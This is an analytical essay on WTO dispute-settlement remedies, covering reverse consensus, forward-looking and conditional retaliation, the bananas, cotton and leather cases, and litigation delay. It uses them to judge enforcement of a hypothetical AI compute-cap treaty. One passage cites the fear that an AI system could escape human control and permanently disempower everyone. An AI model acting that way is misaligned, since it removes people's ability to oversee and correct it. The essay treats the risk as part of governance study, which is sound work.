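# WTO remedies, litigation delay and irreversible AI harms

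## How WTO dispute settlement works and why it is offered as a model for AI rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental body in Geneva whose more than 160 members have agreed on common rules for trade in goods, services and intellectual property. It opened in January 1995 as the successor to the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its members also accepted a procedure for dealing with breaches of the rules, set out in the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU). Several writers on AI now point to this procedure, or to trade agreements more generally, as a model for binding international AI rules.

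WTO members trade concessions with one another. A concession is a promise to treat other members' exports in a certain way, most often a ceiling on a tariff. A country might promise never to charge more than 5 per cent on imported steel, and get in return a ceiling on the tariffs its own farmers face abroad. To suspend a concession is to take the promise back from one particular country, for example by charging 50 per cent on that country's steel alone. Trade lawyers call this retaliation, and it is the heaviest penalty available, since the WTO cannot fine a government.

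### Who does what in a dispute

Five actors matter.

- The complainant is a member government that believes another member has broken the rules. Companies cannot bring cases; a steelmaker has to persuade its government to do so.
- The respondent is the government whose tariff, subsidy or law the complainant attacks.
- The panel is the first-instance tribunal, formed afresh for each case. It has three members, or five if both sides prefer, and the WTO's director-general appoints them if the parties cannot agree on names. The panel finds the facts and decides whether the respondent's measure breaks a WTO agreement.
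- The Appellate Body is a standing tribunal of seven, three of whom hear any one appeal. They rule on points of law only, and may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. The body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.
- The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) is the whole membership of the WTO, meeting to supervise disputes. It sets up panels, adopts their reports, monitors compliance and authorises retaliation. By the count of Ala’i (2026), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, it met 490 times between 1995 and the end of 2024.

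A complainant must first ask for consultations, and many complaints go no further. *A unique contribution*, the WTO's introduction for the general public, reports that only about 130 of nearly 332 cases had reached the full panel process by July 2005. Most of the others had been settled or were still in consultations, a few of them since 1995.

If talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel. *The Remedy Gap* (Brewster 2011) divides what follows into three stages. In the adjudication stage, the panel rules, either side may appeal, and the DSB adopts the result. A losing respondent then gets a grace period, the "reasonable period of time", to change its policy. The compliance stage begins when the respondent reports what it has done. If the complainant thinks the changes are insufficient, a second panel examines them, and either side may appeal that ruling too. The complainant cannot ask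 the DSB for permission to retaliate until the remedy stage. The respondent almost always objects to the amount, so arbitrators, usually the original panel, set a limit equal to the trade harm the breach is causing by then. The limit does not include earlier losses. Once the DSB has approved that figure, the complainant may raise its tariffs.

### Reverse consensus

A panel's report has no force of its own. Formally, the panel only helps the DSB reach a ruling. The DSB is a meeting of governments, including the one that lost the case, but a voting rule keeps that government from blocking the ruling.

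International bodies often decide by consensus, and the DSB does so by default. A decision passes if no member present formally objects, so a single objection is a veto. GATT worked the same way, and the respondent could veto decisions in its own case. In the early decades it could stop a panel from forming. Later practice gave complainants a right to a panel, but the respondent could still block adoption of the report. Respondents often let cases through, which Brewster finds surprising, but other cases dragged on for years without a result.

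The DSU reversed the rule for four decisions: creating a panel, adopting a panel report, adopting an Appellate Body report, and authorising retaliation. Under this "reverse consensus", each goes ahead unless the members agree by consensus to stop it. The complainant is one of those members, so a respondent cannot block a decision unless the complainant agrees. In practice, this makes the four decisions close to automatic. A respondent can delay the creation of a panel by only one meeting. Brewster reported that, as of 2011, the DSB had never failed to adopt an Appellate Body report.

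The WTO has had no working Appellate Body since December 2019. Under Article 16.4 of the DSU, the DSB may not consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete, and no appeal can now be completed. A respondent that loses before the panel can therefore stall the case by appealing, which gives it back something close to the old GATT veto. People who praise the WTO for binding rulings are describing the system as it was designed and as it ran for its first 25 years.

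### The bargain of the Uruguay Round

Governments that wanted different things agreed to put adjudication first and sanctions last. They struck this bargain in the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO.

According to Brewster, the United States and Canada pushed for the more radical reform. The United States complained that nobody could credibly threaten sanctions under GATT. It had already started imposing sanctions unilaterally on countries whose practices it judged illegal or unfair. Traders called these "301 sanctions", after the section of the US Trade Act that permits them. The European Communities (the forerunner of today's European Union) and Japan were less enthusiastic about a court-like system and at first preferred diplomacy, but they insisted that the new system end unilateral American sanctions.

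Both sides got what they cared about most. The United States won compulsory jurisdiction, fixed timetables and sanctions that no respondent could veto. The Europeans and the Japanese won Article 23 of the DSU, which forbids a member to decide for itself that another has broken the rules. A member must go through the procedure, wait out the grace period and get authorisation before it retaliates by suspending concessions or other obligations.

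An injured government thus gave up the power to retaliate immediately, even when the breach was obvious. Brewster calls the resulting period, in which the injured state gets nothing, the remedy gap. According to her, the negotiators foresaw this gap and expected it to be short.

The wait also had a benefit, because a government that must prove its case before it retaliates cannot start a trade war over a mistaken or invented accusation. This was Europe and Japan's worry about Section 301. Two states that suspected each other of secret AI projects would have the same worry, so AI rules with WTO-style enforcement but without the delay would need some other protection against false alarms.

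### Who proposes the WTO as a model for AI

The clearest case is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The Conference is a China-based international organisation, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report. Its contributors looked for lessons in nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping. They took dispute settlement from trade, describing the WTO's version as rule-based, with binding arbitration, and concluded that AI governance needs dispute resolution that is "transparent, impartial, and enforceable".

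This borrows the WTO's process for judging disputes, but the passage on trade does not cover retaliation, what a losing state owes, or how long the winner waits. The contributors do warn that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions, because AI's risks spread further and have less definite boundaries. Elsewhere in the report, they observe that international rule-making takes years while AI systems change monthly or even weekly. They are referring to negotiating rules, but litigation over the rules has the same problem.

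A second proposal, made by the lawyers Kushe and Mugdha (2025) in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, is to write AI rules into free trade agreements between pairs of countries. This would make the rules binding commitments. They consider a global AI treaty improbable because American, European and Chinese regulators are so far apart. They would also create a standing committee with power to interpret the provisions, update technical annexes and carry out joint audits, and require each party to notify the other of AI safety incidents. They do not specify a penalty for breach. Citing WTO figures, they report that only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had any explicit AI provision as of October 2025, and most of those provisions promise only best efforts.

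Some evidence supports the appeal to trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, cites research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. One proposal in the review would restrict trade in AI products with states that lack a safety certificate. But a cap on AI training looks more like arms control than trade or finance, so Hoffman's finding doesn't show that trade-style enforcement would work as well there.

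Most proposals draw on arms control. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, writers on AI institutions turn especially often to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. The IAEA's weakness is enforcement. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which then decides what to do, and that this dependence ended in deadlock over Syria's chemical weapons. The United States and China each hold a veto on the Council, so either could block the response to its own breach of an AI agreement. Reverse consensus was designed to take this power away from a respondent, which is the strongest argument for using the WTO as a model.

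No AI agreement with enforcement of this kind exists. In June 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen international AI instruments and institutions. The newest, which China has proposed to host in Shanghai, had a name and a statement of purpose but none of the machinery it would need to act. Draft treaties can also have modest dispute provisions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a full treaty text under which the parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

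### States A and B

A hypothetical breach makes it easier to judge whether WTO-style enforcement would suit AI. Suppose two rival powers, State A and State B, agree to cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI system, and copy the WTO's dispute procedure into their agreement. In month 0, State A begins a training run that exceeds the cap.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January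 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start regulating at thresholds between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Even if B learns of the run immediately, which is optimistic, it must request consultations and then a panel before it can win a ruling that requires A to comply with the agreement. If the case were about a steel tariff, A would repeal the tariff and B's exporters would regain their market, though nobody would compensate them for the years of lost sales. But A may have finished the training run long before the ruling. It can still shut down the computers and delete the model, but its engineers will keep what they learned, and A cannot undo whatever the model did or helped to build in the meantime.

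From here on, "irreversible harm" means harm that no later compliance, payment or retaliation can undo. Such harm need not benefit A. Scher and colleagues most fear an AI system that escapes human control and permanently disempowers everyone, including the state that built it.

The term "decisive AI capability" is narrower and means a capability that gives its holder a lasting advantage that rivals can no longer contest or punish. If A's run produced one, B would be worse off than a trader with uncompensated losses, because B might hold a valid authorisation to retaliate but be unable to influence A by using it.

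Most breaches of a compute cap would lead to neither outcome. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and a lead that short is not decisive. They also think that AI systems that automate AI research could open a much wider gap within months or a few years, but they say nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities. In month 0, A therefore has to weigh an unknown chance of a very large prize against whatever B can lawfully do to it later. Under WTO rules, B can do nothing until the procedure is finished, and then it can act only against harm that is still going on. The question is whether a remedy that is late and only forward-looking can deter A.

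## What a losing state must do, and what it need not repair

If State B won its case, State A would have to change its conduct, but it would owe B nothing for harm already done. No article of the DSU states that past harm need not be repaired. Arbitrators and trade lawyers have inferred this from several provisions, and Brewster thinks the text allows a different reading.

### The provisions

Article 3.7 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding ranks the ways a dispute can end. A settlement that both sides accept and that is consistent with the WTO agreements comes first. Failing that, the first objective is "usually" the withdrawal of the offending measure. In the Understanding, a "measure" is whatever the complainant challenges, such as a tariff, law, subsidy or licensing decision. Compensation is acceptable only if the respondent cannot practicably withdraw the measure immediately,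 and only until it does. Retaliation is the last resort.

Under Article 19.1, a panel that finds a breach must recommend that the respondent "bring the measure into conformity" with the agreement in question. The panel may suggest how to do this but cannot require a particular method. The respondent's duty under the article does not include repairing harm the measure has already caused. A government that repeals an illegal steel tariff has complied with Article 19.1, even if a foreign steelmaker went bankrupt while the tariff was in force.

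Article 21.3 gives a respondent a "reasonable period of time" to comply only if it cannot practicably comply at once. If the parties don't agree on the length of that period, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. The remedy gap therefore continues even after the measure has been ruled illegal.

Under Article 22.1, compensation and retaliation are "temporary measures", available only if the respondent has not carried out the ruling in time, and neither is preferable to full compliance. Compensation, which does not mean damages here, is voluntary and must be negotiated by the two governments. It normally takes the form of better market access for other goods while the illegal measure lasts.

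Under Article 22.4, retaliation must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the benefits that the complainant should have had under the agreement and has lost. The ceiling therefore depends on the complainant's injury, not on what the respondent gained from the breach or how deliberate the breach was. Once a panel has found a breach, Article 3.8 creates a presumption that the complainant has suffered some loss of this kind, and the respondent has to rebut it. But Article 22.4 sets no date from which to start counting the injury.

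### Prospective and conditional

WTO remedies have two limits, though writers often describe them only as "prospective". A remedy is prospective if it counts only harm that arises after the deadline for compliance, and conditional if it ends once the respondent complies. A treaty could have either limit without the other.

Suppose an illegal tariff costs B $100 million a year, and A's deadline to comply falls exactly three years after the tariff began. The table shows how much retaliation B could impose under four possible rules.

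| Rule | A repeals the tariff at the deadline | A repeals it a year late, before B has authorisation | A keeps the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective and conditional (WTO practice) | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million a year |
| Conditional, but covering past harm (Brewster's reading) | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million a year, plus the $300 million already lost |
| Prospective, but unconditional | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million a year |
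| Covering past harm, and unconditional | $300 million | $400 million | $100 million a year, plus the $300 million already lost |

Brewster argues that the DSU's text requires only the conditional limit. Article 22.1 plainly makes retaliation depend on non-compliance, but the "level of the nullification or impairment" in Article 22.4 could include past losses as well as current ones. She considers this arguably the more natural reading, since nothing in the text excludes past harm. Retaliation would still be conditional, because B could retaliate only while A refused to comply. In her account, arbitrators became used to asking whether a violation was still going on, and slipped into measuring only its current harm.

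Brewster is right that Article 22.4 has no starting date, but Article 22.8 fits the arbitrators' practice better than it fits her reading, because it requires retaliation to stop as soon as the respondent removes the measure. On her reading, a respondent that owed for three past years could comply and so cancel whatever the complainant had not yet collected, which would be a strange way to treat a debt. Her reading is therefore possible but not compelling, and she acknowledges that arbitrators generally don't follow it.

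### Bananas and cotton

Two arbitrations show each limit applied separately. The first concerned the European Communities' rules on banana imports, which Ecuador and others had successfully challenged. The arbitrators' decision, reprinted in the WTO's *European Communities* (2017), opens with Ecuador's request of 8 November 1999 to suspend obligations worth US$450 million under the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. The Europeans had missed their deadline to comply, so the condition for retaliation was met. But in March 2000, as Brewster reports, the arbitrators held that Ecuador could count only the injury it had suffered since the failure to comply, not since the regime began, so the prospective limit alone defeated its claim for the earlier injury.

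Brazil's dispute with the United States over cotton subsidies involved the other limit. An American programme known as Step 2 paid exporters and domestic mills to use American cotton. The United States had to end it by 1 July 2005, but Congress did not repeal it until the summer of 2006. Brazil asked for "one time" countermeasures of $350 million for the payments made in between. A merely prospective remedy would have covered these payments, because they came after the deadline.

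The arbitrators refused in 2009 because, according to McGivern (2009), a trade lawyer's note on the decision, they saw no legitimate basis for countermeasures over past payments under a repealed programme. They rejected Brazil's argument that Article 22.8 limits how long retaliation may last but not whether the DSB can authorise it. They would have needed a finding that a new measure had replaced Step 2 and kept the United States out of compliance, and no panel had made one. The same arbitrators allowed Brazil $147.4 million in countermeasures, based on figures for 2006, over a programme of export credit guarantees that was still running.

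In USTR's *United States* (2009), an oral statement by the office of the US Trade Representative, American lawyers objected that Brazil could have waited five or ten years and still demanded its one-time sanction. The same is true of most debts, and courts deal with it by setting time limits on claims. After the ruling, USTR said it was pleased that the arbitrators had denied the $350 million. The denial meant that Brazil could not retaliate for any of the illegal subsidies the United States had paid in the year after its deadline.

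### The leather case

One WTO panel did apply a remedy retrospectively. In 1996 the United States complained about two Australian schemes that subsidised leather for car interiors. Australia agreed to remove this leather from both schemes from April 1997. It then gave Howe, the country's only producer and exporter of such leather, a grant of A$30 million on condition that Howe did its best to meet sales targets that were in effect export targets. A panel found in May 1999 that the grant was a prohibited export subsidy.

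For export subsidies, Article 4.7 of the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures requires a panel to recommend that the government "withdraw the subsidy without delay", instead of the usual recommendation to bring the measure into conformity with WTO rules. By the time the panel made that recommendation to Australia, Howe had received all the money, so there were no future payments to stop. Australia took back A$8.065 million, the share of the subsidy it attributed to the period after its withdrawal deadline of 14 September 1999. On the same day, it lent Howe's parent company A$13.65 million on easier terms than a bank would have offered.

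The United States objected that this was far too little, and the original panel reconvened to decide whether Australia had complied. The United States spread the grant over the working life of Howe's production assets and put the amount to be repaid at about A$26.3 million, including interest. Both governments nonetheless insisted that the remedy was purely prospective, and disagreed only about how much of the grant should be allocated to future years.

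The WTO compliance panel rejected both calculations in January 2000. It reasoned that recovering any part of a subsidy already paid is retroactive, however the money is allocated over time. It also reasoned that "withdraw" can ordinarily mean "take back", and that if it meant only "stop", Article 4.7 would add nothing to Article 19.1. Under that reading, a government could also escape the ban entirely by paying the whole subsidy before a panel ruled, which the panel called "full absolution". Howe therefore had to repay all A$30 million, which neither government had asked for.

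The panel did not require full repair. It required no interest, because it did not think Article 4.7 was meant to compensate or to take away the benefits Howe had already enjoyed from the money. It also expressly declined to decide whether Article 19.1, the general rule, could ever support a retrospective remedy. Although the panel gave compliance a wider meaning, the United States could still retaliate only if Australia failed to comply.

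Before the ruling, WTO members widely understood the system to protect future trade and not to redress past injury, according to Goh and Ziegler (2003). Members generally criticised the decision, according to Brewster, who knew of no later WTO arbitration panel that had recommended retrospective damages. The Australian government later argued in negotiations on WTO rules that repayment would be too difficult for governments with certain domestic legal systems.

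Even the United States, which had won the case, did not insist on the ruling. Under the US and Australian governments' *Automotive Leather Subsidies Understanding*, signed in June 2000, Howe was to repay A$600,000 a year for twelve years without interest, a total of A$7.2 million. Together with the A$8.065 million repaid in 1999, this was about half of the grant. Australia also had to ensure that Howe's parent company repaid the loan, and it promised no new subsidies for automotive leather. It removed its tariffs until 2012 on unrelated goods, including microwave ovens, outboard motors and skis, which benefited American exporters that had never competed with Howe.

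### Refunds under GATT

The leather panel had some precedent for a backward-looking remedy. GATT practice was inconsistent, according to *Remedies* (2004), a chapter in a handbook on WTO disputes. Panels usually recommended only that the offending government bring its measure into line with the rules, but in several disputes over anti-dumping duties they recommended refunds. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on imports that are priced too low under the trade rules. A government that imposes one unlawfully holds money it had no right to collect.

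In 1984 GATT's members set up a panel on New Zealand's anti-dumping duty on electrical transformers from Finland. The panel recommended that New Zealand revoke the duty and reimburse what it had collected, and GATT's members adopted its report. The panel in GATT (1992) made the same recommendation to the United States, which had imposed duties on Mexican cement in August 1990, but the members never adopted that report.

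These cases are hard to reconcile with Goh and Ziegler's argument that retrospective remedies have no basis in GATT practice. But the remedies were narrower than they look. A refund returns a known sum to the importers who paid it. It does nothing for a Finnish or Mexican manufacturer that lost customers because the duty made its product too expensive. The leather repayment likewise went back to the Australian government, and no American tannery received any of it. In each case the panel identified a sum that someone could repay, but did not try to calculate and repair the damage to the injured country's trade.

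There was nothing to hand back when Norway broke the rules on government procurement in awarding a contract for toll-collection equipment in the city of Trondheim. According to the WTO leather panel, the 1992 GATT panel on Trondheim recognised that the usual recommendation was less than satisfactory for a contract already awarded, but declined to recommend anything else. The European Communities cited Trondheim with approval in the leather case, arguing that a complainant sometimes has no remedy for a violation that is over, and that this had always been a well-known feature of the system.

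### How the practice arose

*Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) argues that governments never deliberately chose a forward-looking system. GATT's Article XXIII, on disputes, allowed the member governments acting together to authorise a suspension of concessions if the circumstances were "serious enough", without having to wait for a deadline to pass. Clair Wilcox, who had chaired the negotiations, wrote in 1949 that the negotiators regarded suspension as a way of restoring the balance between the parties. If one side took back a concession, the other could take back something of equal value, and both would keep trading on the reduced terms. Wilcox also predicted that governments would use suspension as a penalty.

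The practice of giving a losing state time to comply began with the first serious GATT case. In 1951 a working party, the forerunner of a GATT panel, found that American limits on dairy imports were serious enough to justify suspending trade obligations, but advised the Netherlands and Denmark to give the United States a reasonable period of time to correct the situation. The United States did not comply, and in 1952 the Netherlands got permission to cap its imports of American wheat flour at 60,000 tons, slightly above the 57,000 it had proposed. It never applied the cap, and GATT never authorised another suspension.

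In 1955, a working party rejected a proposal for permanent rebalancing because its members did not want to treat compensation as a satisfactory alternative to removing an illegal measure. In 1962, a panel hearing Uruguay's complaint against several other members set out a two-stage procedure, with a recommendation to remove the measure followed by possible retaliation if the respondent did not remove it. The GATT Secretariat described this sequence as the normal course of a dispute in a 1965 note. Governments adopted the sequence in 1979 as part of a written description of GATT's customary practice, which is the origin of DSU Article 3.7.

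The decisions Vidigal describes mostly came from working parties and panels, and the 1965 note restated what a panel had laid down three years earlier. His conclusion describes a decades-long dialogue among adjudicators, disputing governments and the Secretariat. That is closer to the evidence than his claim that the Secretariat largely developed the system's key features in the 1950s and 1960s. By the time governments wrote the DSU, the practice of ignoring past harm was about forty years old, which helps to explain why arbitrators read the silence in Article 22.4 as they do.

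The drafters of an AI agreement could easily adopt this practice without noticing. Vidigal observes that virtually every trade agreement now reproduces it, which would include most of the free trade agreements where Kushe and Mugdha want to put AI rules. If A and B copied the DSU's wording, their first arbitrators could consult decades of trade decisions and would find no reason in the text to depart from them. If the drafters wanted A to answer for past harm, they would have to say so explicitly.

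### Full reparation in general international law

Outside special systems like the WTO's, a state that breaks international law has to repair the damage. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave the classic statement of this rule in 1928, in a dispute between Germany and Poland over a nitrate factory at Chorzów. It held, in a passage quoted in *Remedies*, that the state must do all it can to "wipe out all the consequences" of its breach, and must restore the situation that would probably have existed if it had obeyed the law. In its first case, the court's successor, the International Court of Justice, awarded damages to the United Kingdom after mines in Albanian waters struck two British warships in the Corfu Channel.

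The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated this law in 2001 in its Articles on the responsibility of states. Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury that a wrongful act has caused, and Article 34 lists three forms of reparation. Restitution, in Article 35, means putting things back as they were before the act, unless that is materially impossible or the burden would be far out of proportion to the benefit. Compensation, in Article 36, covers any damage that restitution has not made good, including lost profits, if it can be valued in money. Satisfaction, in Article 37, covers any remaining injury and can be an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology, for example. The state also has a separate duty, in Article 30, to stop the wrongful conduct, and this is the only one of these duties with a close counterpart in DSU Article 19.1.

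Under Article 55, the Commission's general rules do not apply where, and to the extent that, special rules of international law govern the consequences of a breach. The DSU is the usual example. A WTO member seeking redress for a breach must use the DSU's procedures, which provide no damages. Lawyers can still argue over how far the DSU displaces the general rules, since a treaty with no provision on past harm does not obviously exclude reparation for it. In practice, WTO arbitrators have treated the system as complete.

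If A and B's compute agreement contained no provisions on remedies, the general law would apply, and A would owe full reparation for a breach. Under Article 55, B would give up that claim by adopting WTO-style remedies, a loss that is easy to overlook. In exchange, B would get a tribunal that A could not refuse to attend, which the general law does not provide. B might well accept those terms.

However, full reparation would not solve the problem of irreversible harm. If nobody can restore the earlier situation, Article 35 excuses A from restitution, and B can claim only money and an apology. Money can reasonably replace a factory or a damaged ship, but it is harder to say what sum would compensate B for permanently losing its ability to defend itself, or why a state that had acquired such power over B would pay.

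### A WTO rule for something that can run out

The WTO has begun to protect fish stocks as well as market access. Its Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which members adopted in June 2022 and which took effect in September 2025, prohibits subsidies for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, for fishing of overfished stocks, and for fishing on parts of the high seas where no regional body manages the catch. A subsidised fleet can reduce a fish population so far that it takes decades to recover, if it recovers at all.

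For breaches of the three bans, Article 10 of the agreement applies the same procedure as in the case of Howe's leather grant, so a panel would recommend that the government withdraw the subsidy. If the panel followed the leather ruling, the government would have to recover the money from its fleet, but on the more usual view it would only have to stop paying. Neither remedy would restore the fish stocks, and no provision requires the losing state to pay for restocking.

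The prohibitions themselves provide the protection, and they apply whether or not another country has lost any trade. A government may still subsidize fishing of overfished stocks if it has measures in place to rebuild them to a sustainable level. For stocks whose condition is unknown, members accepted only a duty to take "special care" and exercise due restraint when they grant subsidies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge similar uncertainty about which training runs are dangerous. A firm cap on computing power would therefore be stricter than anything WTO members agreed to for fish stocks whose condition is unknown.

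Late compliance still helps a fishery. If a government stops its fishing subsidies after three years, there will be fewer fish than before, but those that remain can breed. Late compliance would also help after some breaches of an AI agreement, but not after others.

### Three breaches by State A

Suppose the agreement between A and B also makes each state responsible for AI companies on its territory. What A must do after losing a dispute depends on whether the challenged measure still exists when the ruling arrives.

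The first case is a continuing breach, in which A allows a company to go on selling an AI service that has failed the agreement's safety tests. A can bring this measure into conformity by ordering the company to withdraw the service, or to fix it and pass the tests. If A misses its deadline, B can retaliate for the harm the service is still doing, and A can end the retaliation by complying. This case is close to the steel tariff for which the system was built. People the service has already injured get nothing through the agreement, but compliance protects people it would otherwise have injured later.

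A tribunal can order much less once a breach is complete. Suppose a government laboratory in A publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. After the ruling, A could take down the download page and forbid its own citizens to share the file. It would then have a good case that it had complied, even though copies would remain on other people's computers. In trade disputes, according to Brewster, arbitrators do not allow sanctions once a state has removed the violation, even if its effects continue. Special wording like that in the subsidies agreement would not help much here, because A could get Howe's money back but cannot recall a file that strangers have copied.

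Or suppose that A used an AI system to break into B's power grid, and that the intrusion ended before B filed its complaint. A would have nothing to withdraw. A panel could declare the intrusion illegal and perhaps recommend that A delete any data it stole. B might be able to calculate its losses closely, and general international law would entitle it to claim them. But under the copied DSU rules B could not use the figure, because there would be no continuing measure that A had failed to bring into conformity. B would be in much the same position as the losing bidders in Trondheim.

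The third breach is the training run above the cap in month 0. Assume that it has finished and has given A a decisive AI capability. Whether A still has anything to bring into conformity depends on the wording of the agreement. If the parties promised only not to train such a model, the breach ended on the last day of training, and A can comply by not doing it again while keeping the model. If they also promised not to keep or use one, A is in breach every day that the model exists, and deletion becomes the natural way to comply. The subsidies agreement has this second kind of wording, since members may "neither grant nor maintain" a prohibited subsidy, as the WTO leather panel noted. An AI agreement could similarly require parties to "neither train nor retain" a model above the cap.

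Regulators have used deletion as a remedy before. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, along with some of the pictures. But Everalbum was a small company under a domestic regulator, whereas State B would have to make sure that a rival government had kept no copy of a file that fits on a few hard drives. A panel under the copied rules could suggest deletion but not require it, so State A might offer to lock the model away instead, and the two states would have to litigate whether that was enough.

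A could also delete the model and keep its value. Before deleting it, A could train a successor on the model's answers (distillation), perhaps with little enough computing power to stay under the cap. It could also keep the model's software and discoveries. In the leather case, Australia recovered A$8.065 million and lent out a larger sum on the same day. The panel treated the two transactions as one and concluded that Australia had withdrawn nothing. A panel willing to look at substance in this way could find that A had not complied if it deleted the model but kept a distilled copy, though B would first have to discover the copy.

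Even complete and honest deletion would not undo what A had already done with the model, such as disabling B's defences. The conditional limit makes this worse because, under the cotton decision, A could miss its deadline and still avoid retaliation by deleting the model before the arbitrators ruled. The value of deletion to B therefore depends on how long A can use the model before it has to delete it.

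## How long it takes to reach authorised retaliation

Under the deadlines in the DSU, a complainant can get from its first complaint to authorised retaliation in a little over three years, even if the respondent contests every step. Brazil needed seven years in the cotton dispute, and the United States and the European Union needed fifteen years each in their disputes over aircraft subsidies. Since December 2019, a respondent that loses before a panel has also been able to stop the process altogether by appealing.

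### The stages and their deadlines

The WTO's dispute deadlines were largely an American demand. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, report that negotiators spent much of their time reproducing the deadlines of Section 301, the law the United States used to impose sanctions unilaterally. The negotiators hoped the United States would stop acting alone if the WTO kept to strict deadlines.

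A case begins when the complainant requests consultations. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complainant can ask the DSB to establish a panel. The panel should finish within six months of the appointment of its members and must circulate its report within nine months of being established. An appeal should take 60 days and may not take more than 90. The DSB then has 30 days to adopt the Appellate Body's report, or 60 days to adopt the panel's report if nobody appeals.

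The reasonable period of time starts at adoption. If the parties then disagree about whether the respondent has complied, a compliance panel has 90 days to decide, and either party may appeal again. Arbitrators set the amount of retaliation last. Article 22.6 gives them until 60 days after the reasonable period ends, a deadline they cannot meet if a compliance panel goes first.

Hoekman and colleagues calculated averages for most of these stages, using disputes from 1995 to mid-2020. They give no average for the arbitration over retaliation, so the last row of the table uses the cotton and aircraft disputes.

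| Stage | Treaty limit | Actual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations, until a panel is established | 60 days | 5.4 months |
| Panel, from establishment to circulated report | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 4.3 months |
| Adoption by the DSB | 30 days after an appeal, 60 without one | No average available |
| Reasonable period of time | 15 months (guideline) | 9.7 months if the parties agree on it, 11.5 if an arbitrator sets it |
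| Compliance panel | 90 days | 13.2 months |
| Appeal from the compliance panel | 60 days, at most 90 | 5.4 months |
| Arbitration on the level of retaliation, and authorisation | Arbitration within 60 days of the end of the reasonable period | 16 to 19 months after adoption of the compliance ruling, in three large cases |

Panels are the main source of delay. The first panel takes about eight months longer than it should, and a compliance panel takes more than four times its limit. Appeals exceed their limit by much less, although US complaints about lateness have mostly been about the Appellate Body. The reasonable period is the only stage that is usually shorter than the DSU provides for.

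Few disputes go through every stage. Taylor (2017), in *Beyond Retaliation*, counted eleven that had gone to retaliation and beyond, and she cites estimates that losing respondents complied in between 83 and 95 per cent of cases. Adding up the averages therefore shows how long a dispute takes when the respondent contests every stage, which is not typical.

### Whether cases have become slower

Brewster measured the time from the establishment of a panel to the adoption of the final report. When one side appealed, the average was 16.7 months for 1995–1999, 19.6 months for 2000–2004 and 24.9 months for 2005–2009. The DSU allows about 12 months for appealed cases, or 16 if the panel and the Appellate Body both use their extensions. Without an appeal, the average rose from 14 to 17 months, while the normal limit is nine. The figures for 2005–2009 cover only 13 appealed cases, and some disputes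 from those years were still running when she wrote, so the final average may be higher.

In later data from Hoekman and colleagues, the average panel and appeal times, plus a month for adoption, add up to a little over 22 months. That is less than Brewster's last figure, but it covers 25 years, including the faster early cases, so it doesn't show that the WTO got quicker after 2009.

By contrast, a comparison by the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, found that the first ten WTO panels took between 226 and 455 days from establishment to a public report, while the ten most recent in 2019 took about twice as long. The Cato Institute cites South Korea's complaint about American duties on washing machines, in which the panel stage lasted 779 days, including 149 before the panel had its members. The appeal took another 141 days, and an arbitrator then gave the United States 15 months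 to comply. That period ended more than four years after South Korea requested consultations in August 2013, and no retaliation had yet taken place.

### How a respondent gains time

Some cases are slow because they are hard, but Brewster points out that a respondent can make its case harder by raising more defences and submitting more documents, and that it pays no extra damages for the added months. She quotes two trade lawyers, Gary Horlick and Judith Coleman, who wrote in 2007 that lawyers for WTO members openly say "they are taking every delay they can".

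Choosing the panel can also cause delay. The WTO Secretariat proposes names, which the parties may reject only for compelling reasons, but Hoekman and colleagues found that parties routinely reject them. The director-general ends up appointing about 70 per cent of panelists. The parties may request this after 20 days, so the delay should be short, though it was not for the washing-machine panel.

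When an arbitrator sets the reasonable period of time, complainants ask for very short periods, respondents ask for long ones, and arbitrators tend to split the difference. A respondent therefore has good reason to ask for more time than it needs.

A respondent can add more than a year by claiming that it has already complied, even if it has done very little. The complainant must then get a compliance panel to reject the claim, and perhaps win an appeal. After losing a case about online gambling, for example, the United States reported that it was in compliance because its Justice Department had confirmed the legal position the government had taken during the case.

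According to Brewster, nobody requested a compliance panel until December 1998, when the European Communities did so in the bananas dispute. By then, panels had issued 18 reports in other cases. The DSB set up four more compliance panels within a year.

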